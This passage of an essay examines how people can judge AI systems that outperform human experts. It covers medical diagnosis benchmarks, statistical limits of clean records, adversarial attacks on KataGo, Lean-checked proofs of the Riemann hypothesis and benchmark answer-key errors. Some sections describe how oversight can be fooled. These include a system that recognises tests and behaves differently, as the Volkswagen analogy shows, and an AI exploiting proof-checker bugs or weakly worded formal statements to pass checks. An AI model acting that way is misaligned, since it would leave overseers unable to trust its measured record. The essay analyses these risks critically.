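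The AI researcher Kate Crawford answered, "Let's talk about the 10%." She asked what would happen if the AI surgeon had learned from data with too many white men and consistently did worse with other patients. Suppose it cures 95% of the patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of its cases, and 70% of everyone else. Its overall cure rate is still 90%, but patients outside the large group would be better off with a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients in both groups. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, a Spanish-language reply to Hinton, also argues that the choice of surgeon depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

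Both replies support finer measurement more than they support explanation. A hospital could answer Crawford by publishing separate cure rates for each group, without anyone looking inside the black box. But somebody has to know which groups to compare. Doctors recognized the pneumonia predictions as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. If a system understood its field better than any human, people might not know where to look for its failures.

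Hinton also made the choice easier by stipulating the cure rates. In practice somebody has to measure them, and it can take years to find out whether a surgeon has cured a cancer.

### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People are often mistaken about their own motives and are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer may reject an applicant for looking scruffy and later sincerely say that the reason was the applicant's income. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that regulators should be able to insist on more transparent AI in areas such as medicine and law, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues called this a double standard,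 because human decision-makers in those areas could not meet that standard either. They still supported a right to the kind of explanation people ordinarily give each other, which names the main considerations behind a decision.

A double standard is fair if machines and people differ in some way that matters, and Günther and Kasirzadeh defend one for certain situations in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. People have long experience of how other people go wrong. A surgeon can guess what mistakes a tired colleague will make, but few people would have guessed that a small printed patch could make an image classifier label other objects as toasters. A flaw in a system that thousands of hospitals use can also harm patients in all of them, while a doctor's blind spot harms only her own patients, and asking the same system again will not reveal the flaw. These differences justify demanding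 stronger evidence for machines, but more testing could supply that evidence just as well as an explanation could.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, also takes a middle position, finding a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can still make the doctors who work with it more accurate. Koskinen's doubt about whether such explanations are faithful would remain, but a trial could settle whether they help doctors make better decisions.

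A system's good record also puts pressure on the doctor to follow its advice. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, examine life-critical care, where a doctor may be unable to assess a system's output on the spot. They call her dependence harmful when this inability leaves her morally obliged to comply, because she could not at that moment justify the risk of refusing. For example, a system in intensive care might recommend a drug when the doctor has a vague sense that something is wrong. If she refuses and the patient dies, she will have ignored a system known to be more accurate than she was, without being able to give a reason.

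London could reply that if the system is more accurate, patients benefit from her compliance. That is true on average, but it leaves out cases, like those Lange's exceptions would cover, in which she has noticed something the system never received. In an emergency she may not have time to work out what she has noticed. The stronger the system's record, the harder it becomes for her to act on a half-formed doubt, even a good one. Pozzi and colleagues think that better design of doctors' digital working environment can reduce the problem.

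### A test with known answers

In October 2026 Microsoft announced new results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, alongside a paper in *Science*. An earlier report, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the system is tested. MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading candidate.

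The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the file doesn't mention, the model invents a plausible result. The researchers first tried answering "Not Available", but participants could take that as a hint that they were on the wrong track.

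According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, and did not measure whether any real patient would have done better.

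The researchers knew the correct diagnosis for each journal case because the published article gave it. In the 2025 version of the test, a third language model scored each answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale written by physicians. It counted an answer as correct if any difference from the published diagnosis would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. To check the grading, Microsoft's physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the model about five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

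So MAI-DxO is much better than a physician working alone at finding diagnoses that doctors had already made by other means. This is good evidence about how it would perform on future patients whose diagnoses doctors can eventually confirm. It is weaker evidence about patients whom nobody has managed to diagnose, because a case without a known answer could not be scored. Those patients may have the most to gain from a superhuman diagnostician. The invented test results are another weakness, because a language model predicted what such a patient's test would show, and real results may differ.

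Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. This will replace simulated patients with real ones, but if the system is better than the physicians, a disagreement won't show that the system is wrong. The researchers will also need to follow the patients until evidence other than a physician's opinion shows who was right.

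### What a clean record proves

If the 304 journal cases are a fair sample of similar cases, MAI-DxO's score of 83% is accurate to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to show that it beats the physicians. Showing that a system almost never makes a mistake takes far more cases.

Suppose a system gives wrong answers at a rate p and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A system with a higher error rate would be less likely to make no mistakes. Testers who see no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n cases with no errors is 3/n.

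| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors per million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |

A single error in 300 cases would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Reaching a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error. If experts have to establish the right answers, a team that could verify 20 cases every working day would need about six years to get through them.

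The bound is also easy to misuse. If a company tests 20 systems that each have an error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get through 300 cases without a mistake. Anyone who sees only that system's result will overestimate its accuracy. Cases may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 patients come from ten hospitals, with 30 from each, and the system's errors tend to cluster by hospital because each has its own scanner. Even if the correlation between patients at the same hospital is a modest 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples shows that the 300 patients provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. The bound then rises to nearly 4%.

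A more basic assumption is that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists therefore can't justify relying on a deep learning system by its past accuracy alone. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. Because the networks are opaque, scientists often can't tell in advance which ones will fail. Duede also points out that in many fields, events that seem very unlikely are collectively quite common. If a thousand diseases each affected one patient in 100,000, together they would affect 1% of patients, and a test on 300 people would include only about three who had any of them. A system that missed all thousand diseases could still be right 99% of the time.

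Duede believes scientists can be justified in relying on these systems, but on grounds other than the record. His objections seem strongest against a record that developers compile before releasing a system. A hospital that keeps checking a system's answers against its own patients' outcomes has to assume much less, because last month's patients are usually a reasonable guide to next month's. It should still start a new record when the software changes.

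The system must also behave the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and fully turn on their pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the test thousands of times would not have given better evidence of the cars' emissions on the road, for the same reason that a thousand followers did not make Goldman's guru more credible. A clean record is evidence of good behaviour only if a badly behaved system would be less likely to produce it. If a badly behaved system can recognise tests, it may be just as likely as a good one to have a clean record.

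Researchers in West Virginia had exposed the cars' real emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. Testers can similarly check an AI system's answers during real use. They could also build tests that the system can't distinguish from real use, but that becomes harder as the system gets better at noticing the difference.

### Superhuman on average

The board game Go provided an early warning about relying on average performance. In 2022 the program KataGo could play far better than any human professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. In the final version of their study, from 2023, this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one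 of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's earlier victories were good evidence of how it would do in ordinary games. But an opponent looking for a weakness does not choose positions at random, so the error rate in ordinary games puts no limit on how often that opponent can win.

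KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several members of the original team, tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, most of which won with variations of the same trick.

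These results show that a system can outplay every human on average and still make mistakes that an amateur can exploit. They are a few years old, and they don't show that current systems in other fields have comparable flaws. The danger is greatest where somebody gains from fooling the system, as with insurance claims or computer security. Patients rarely try to trick a program that diagnoses them, so its record of accuracy is less exposed to this problem.

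Go also has simple rules for deciding who has won, so Pelrine and everyone else could see that he had captured the stones. In a field without such rules, people might mistake an equally bad blunder by a superhuman system for a brilliant move that they were not clever enough to understand.

### When do people find out?

All these calculations depend on somebody eventually learning whether each answer was right. This takes a day or two for a forecast of tomorrow's weather, or for a diagnosis of a growth that a surgeon is about to remove and send to a laboratory. A system that answers such questions can build a record of several thousand cases within weeks. Kahneman and Klein thought that experts need quick, clear feedback to develop good intuitions, and people judging an expert need it just as much.

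Other answers can be checked only after a long wait, as with Goldman's eclipse of 2130. If an AI system recommends cancer treatments that doctors judge by five-year survival, and the company replaces the system every year, the survival record will always describe a retired system. People can look at earlier signs instead, but these can mislead. Doctors had taken the suppression of irregular heartbeats as a sign that a drug protected heart attack survivors. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave survivors drugs known to have this effect, and by 1991 it had shown that patients on two of them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

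Correct answers that emerge later can still help researchers test a system on questions that only it can answer today. Researchers could use MAI-DxO to diagnose patients whose doctors are stumped, seal its answers, and open them when a new genetic test or a post-mortem establishes the diagnosis. This would come closer to measuring superhuman diagnosis than the published cases do. It would still leave out patients whose illness nobody ever identifies, and the system might do worse with them.

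Sometimes a patient never finds out whether the advice was right, as with the fillings that Swiss dentists recommended. Researchers can still test such advice by studying groups. If they follow a system's advice for a randomly chosen half of a large number of patients and use ordinary care for the rest, they can find out which half ends up healthier, even though no single patient learns what the other choice would have brought. This is why London put so much weight on trials. Trials greatly extend what people can learn from outcomes, but they require many similar decisions, and everyone must agree on which results are better.

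Measured accuracy is harder to rely on when a decision can be made only once and cannot be undone. Suppose that a system recommends releasing a genetically altered mosquito that will spread through the wild population and wipe it out. The system may have an excellent record on laboratory colonies, and perhaps on an isolated island, but the first full test of its advice is the release itself. How far that record justifies trust depends on how closely a continent resembles an island in the relevant ways, which ecologists would have to judge. If the system knows more ecology than all of them, it may be the best-informed judge of whether to trust its own record.

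## Can people accept a result that can be checked but not understood?

If people can check an answer, it makes no difference how an adviser found it or how often the adviser has been wrong before, so they need the adviser's record only when they cannot check.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn takes 23 attempts, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking becomes enormous for longer numbers, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on it.

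In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a challenge number with 270 digits. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), so on average more than a thousand GPUs must have been running at once.

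The answer is easy to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors, which have 135 digits each. One ends in 919 and the other in 489. Multiplying those endings gives 449,391, so the product of the factors must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A laptop can confirm the other 267 digits in far less than a second. Anyone who does so can accept the result without having to trust Weis or Claude.

Few mathematical claims can be checked by multiplying two numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about infinitely many numbers, so no list of examples could establish it. Mathematicians need a proof, which can be very hard to check.

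### How a proof assistant works

About a hundred years ago, as Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recounts, David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof. It is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom (a basic assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A fragment of such a list, in ordinary words, might look like this:

1. For every whole number n, if 6 divides n, then 3 divides n.
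2. If 6 divides 42, then 3 divides 42.
3. 6 divides 42.
4. 3 divides 42.

Suppose lines 1 and 3 have already been proved. Line 2 follows from line 1 by replacing n with 42. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 by the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together give B. A program can check both steps by comparing the form of the sentences, without any information about what division is.

Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs this way, because even a modest theorem would take too many lines. A proof assistant such as Lean makes it practical. A person or an AI system states the theorem in a formal language, then writes code for the proof. The assistant turns this code into elementary steps and passes them to the kernel, a small program that checks each one. Users can also cite theorems that others have proved. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 of them, according to *What mathematicians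 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

The kernel is the part that people have to trust. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, as a few hundred lines of code with ten rules of inference and three axioms. No other part of the program can add a theorem, so a mistake elsewhere may block a valid proof but should not let an invalid one through. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor, a student or an AI system that nobody understands.

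### The referees who gave up

Mathematicians turned to this method before AI could write proofs, because some human proofs had become too long for referees to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations.

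The journal appointed twelve referees. Their review dragged on for years "until the referees became exhausted and quit," Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They had checked many individual claims, found them essentially correct, and become strongly convinced that the approach worked, but they could not reliably check every step. The full proof was not published until 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

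Hales had by then started a project to prove the theorem formally. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the work, which took an estimated 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of code. They finished in 2014. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, though the hardest calculation takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

While formalizing the proof, Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors and one more significant one in the most technically difficult part of the written argument. They had also rewritten much of the proof to make it easier to formalize, so they could not certify that the 1998 version was free of errors. But they had shown that the theorem was true, which the referees had been unable to confirm.

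Hales's proof is a good precedent for accepting a proof that human referees cannot fully check. It is a weaker precedent for accepting one that nobody understands, because Hales and his collaborators had written the argument themselves and could explain how it worked. Formalizing it also took them longer than the referees had spent checking it, but AI has since made formalization much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which human mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Hales reports that the project generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

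### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

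On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

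Alpöge had guided the work for weeks and supplied some of the main ideas, but toward the end Claude was working in areas of mathematics that he had not mastered. He had a complete argument and good evidence that it was correct but, unusually for the author of a proof, he depended on Claude for parts of it, much as Hardwig's physicists had depended on one another.

Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The people who maintain and use Lean and its library worked through them in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers:

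1. **Is the formal statement correct?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
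4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The communities certified the proof with "full confidence". They had run the last set of checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Their certificate covered the Riemann hypothesis itself. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also checked the generalized version. He reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). An independent kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them and found no errors. Sutherland (2026) reports similar checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof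 of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The new proof had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By the next day Rubinstein had run it through six kernels, all of which accepted it.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude only operated the checkers, some of which are older than the AI systems that write such proofs. Anyone who doesn't trust an AI to help check AI-written proofs can download the code and run the same programs without Claude.

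### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

The Riemann hypothesis is proved in Hilbert's sense, but Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who both work on the philosophy of mathematics and science, think that mathematicians should want more. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that a person can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that experts can discuss them and pass them on.

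They give two main reasons. First, a mathematician can in principle confirm a theorem by going through its proof alone, "without having to trust anyone else." Second, for most of history, proving a new theorem required understanding the ideas that made it true, which other mathematicians could then use. Seventeen million lines of Lean provide neither benefit in the traditional way, because no person could read them all and, so far, nobody has extracted all the ideas in them.

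The point about testimony seems the weaker of the two. Most people who believe the result rely on the word of the Lean community, but most people who believed Hales's theorem also relied on someone's word. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checks themselves. They then depend on the kernel, much as a biologist depends on a microscope. Koskinen's worry about opaque instruments doesn't apply, because people understand how a kernel works. Duede himself considers opacity harmless when scientists test a system's suggestion by other means, and here the kernels do the testing.

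The loss of understanding is more serious. A mathematician who knows only that the hypothesis is true doesn't know why, or whether the same method would settle other problems. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but it is a working draft. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims that it does not prove, though the Lean code contains a complete proof. Another early guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the code. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

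Others put reliability first. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and for the unmatched reliability it gives science and civilization. A formal proof provides that reliability whether or not it is enlightening. Nesterov draws a comparison with software: people happily use neural networks that play chess or recognize cats, and regard them as programs because they run, although nobody can explain what all the numbers inside them are doing.

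A theorem also keeps much of its practical value for people who don't understand its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to give the right answer only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. A programmer can now use the test with certainty without understanding the new proof, just as a navigator can use a theorem in trigonometry without understanding its proof.

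De Toffoli and Duede have a good case that the work on the Riemann hypothesis is unfinished, and most mathematicians would probably agree. But that isn't a reason to doubt the theorem in the meantime. Whether to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people understand is largely a decision about what mathematics is for.

### What the computer cannot settle

People still have to make judgments about a formal proof, including whether the checker is sound. In 2026 AI agents became very good at finding software bugs, and they found some in Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the resulting worry that an AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof. Breitner had not seen any system attempt this unless someone had asked it to.

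Joachim Breitner's response was con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote under his close supervision, together with a proof that any mathematics it accepts is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), some risk remains because the official kernel checked that proof, the proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, to make a second checker. To get past all the kernels, a false proof would need to exploit a flaw in each of them. Kernels written by different programmers in different languages come closer to Goldman's conditional independence than most pairs of human referees do.

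Checking a proof with many kernels doesn't protect against a badly worded theorem. The Xena post gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to miss but fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

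In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed a proof that passes checking but does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis in effect required the sum of the two primes minus the target to be zero, rather than requiring the sum to equal the target. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for 20 and every other even number from 6 upward. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid even though the statement it proved was worthless.

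Real cases usually involve less deception. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

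The more new definitions a statement needs, the harder it is to check. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already had it. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is decent evidence that no mistake made the statement false, but a mistake could still have made it easier to prove than the real theorem.

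A correct formal theorem does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because this result concerns all possible texts, experts can still agree on one short statement, but people cannot leave all translation to a machine with a guarantee that it will be correct.

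### The Yang–Mills committee

The physicists and mathematicians who examined another of OpenAI's proofs had to do this work by hand. The proof concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI presented a Lean proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and a committee of five, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, set out to review it.

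The committee described its progress in a series of statements. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that early in November they were checking that the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November they had finished with the first submission. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

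The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A proof checker's kernel could not have detected this, because the proof itself was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

The people who noticed the weakness were exceptionally well qualified. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. They did not need to be able to find the proof, or even follow all of it, but they had to know what the theory was meant to be. That is encouraging for people who will have to supervise superhuman systems, since recognising the right question takes less ability than answering it. It would be less encouraging if a system announced a theorem about objects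 it had invented, because no human expert would already have an idea of what the definitions should say.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't show whether earlier work was credited or whether the result is worth having. A computer could prove true statements about arbitrary numbers forever without producing one that anybody wanted. Checking also doesn't settle what to formalize or how. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to that goal but worry about calls to reach it as quickly as possible. They think a well-coordinated effort could greatly expand discovery, while a bad one would probably do lasting damage.

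### Questions with no formal statement

Formal checking can extend beyond pure mathematics when people can say exactly what they want. Hales and colleagues mention that programmers have already proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A program is a precise object, and its designers can write down what it should do. If a superhuman system wrote a better version of seL4, people could ask for a proof that it met the same specification and would not need to follow the code. They would still have to decide whether the specification covered everything they cared about.

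A proof assistant could check only part of a medical diagnosis. Suppose MAI-DxO concludes that a patient's cough and swollen glands come from sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A proof assistant could check that this conclusion follows from certain premises, for example that a biopsy showed a particular pattern and that this pattern means sarcoidosis once infections are ruled out. It could not check that the laboratory labelled the right sample, that the pathologist read it correctly, or that doctors have defined the disease correctly. Diagnoses usually go wrong on these points rather than in their logic.

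Most of science has the same difficulty. A chemist can prove that a reaction should occur if certain equations describe the molecules, but only an experiment can show whether the equations are right. A formal proof may still be useful because it leaves only the premises in doubt, and people can examine those. But if a superhuman system's premises came from its own analysis of millions of measurements, people might be no better able to judge the premises than the conclusion.

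People often disagree about the goal of a policy as well as the facts. A government might ask an AI system for a tax that reduces pollution without hurting the poor. To state this goal formally, somebody has to choose how much pollution to cut, over how many years, which households count as poor, and how much loss counts as hurting them. Economists and voters disagree about all of these choices. A system could prove that its tax meets one definition of the goal even though a slightly different definition would rule it out. A minister who saw only the word "proved" would not know that whoever wrote the definition had already made the important decision.

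The same is true of the genetically altered mosquito. An AI system might prove that, in a given mathematical model, the alteration spreads through the whole population and does no harm to other species. Even if every kernel accepted the proof, ecologists would still have to decide whether the model left out a bird that eats the mosquitoes, or a second species that would move in once they were gone.

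## Who can review an AI system's work when no human is its equal?

A proof assistant cannot show that a model of a mosquito population has left out a relevant bird species. People rely on reviewers for such judgments and choose those reviewers partly by their credentials, most of which ultimately depend on some kind of examination.

An examination can test candidates only up to the examiners' own level. A candidate who knows more than the examiners earns no extra marks for it and can lose some. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that some drugs used to suppress irregular heartbeats increased deaths among heart attack survivors, a medical student who wrote that they might do so would probably have lost the mark.

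### An exam at the limit of what experts know

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known attempt to test AI systems at the top of human expertise. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90% on popular ones such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They offered a prize pool of $500,000, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the 2,500 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The best model scored 8% in the first results, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

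Few people could check the answer key, and the organisers made errors in it more likely by accepting only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models get 80% of the sound questions right. The models fail 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question counts as a failure. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the questions that remain.

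In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI research agent and human experts. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas. The exam's makers then did their own check and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the public questions.

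Experts can disagree with a correct answer key, so these figures are not error rates. But if 15% of the official answers were wrong, a candidate who knew everything would score about 85%. A system that scored 74% might be losing more marks to the examiners' mistakes than to its own, and another system that made the same mistakes as the examiners could score higher.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An answer key with fewer errors better tests whether a system has reached expert level. It may not help much beyond that level, because the obvious questions to drop are those on which the best experts disagree, and a superhuman system might have something to add on those questions.

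Other tests have problems too. Epoch AI looked at eight AI benchmarks in October 2026. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

People can test an AI system on questions they cannot answer themselves if they can learn the answers another way, by waiting for an outcome or running a checker. When neither is possible, they need a reviewer as capable as the system being tested, and perhaps only another AI system will be.

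### What is a second model's agreement worth?

As Goldman's example of the guru and his followers showed, a second opinion is worth little if the second expert would have agreed with the first even when the first was wrong. Researchers can measure this in AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

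To see how this affects the value of agreement, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. One gives an answer, which has 4:1 odds of being right, and the other then gives the same answer.

| How the two models' mistakes are related | Chance of agreement if the first is right | Chance of agreement if the first is wrong | Ratio | New odds | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
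| Unrelated | 0.80 | 0.07 | 12 | 48:1 | 2% |
| Same wrong option 60% of the time when both err | 0.80 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 27:1 | 4% |
| As above, and the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong | 0.875 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 12:1 | 8% |

The 60% is the measured average. The half is an assumption, but a fairly natural one, since some questions are hard for every model. Agreement between the models is still useful here, but it leaves four times as many errors as we would expect if they were independent.

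Some pairs of models shared far more of their errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A user who checked one model's answer against the other's would have learned almost nothing from the second.

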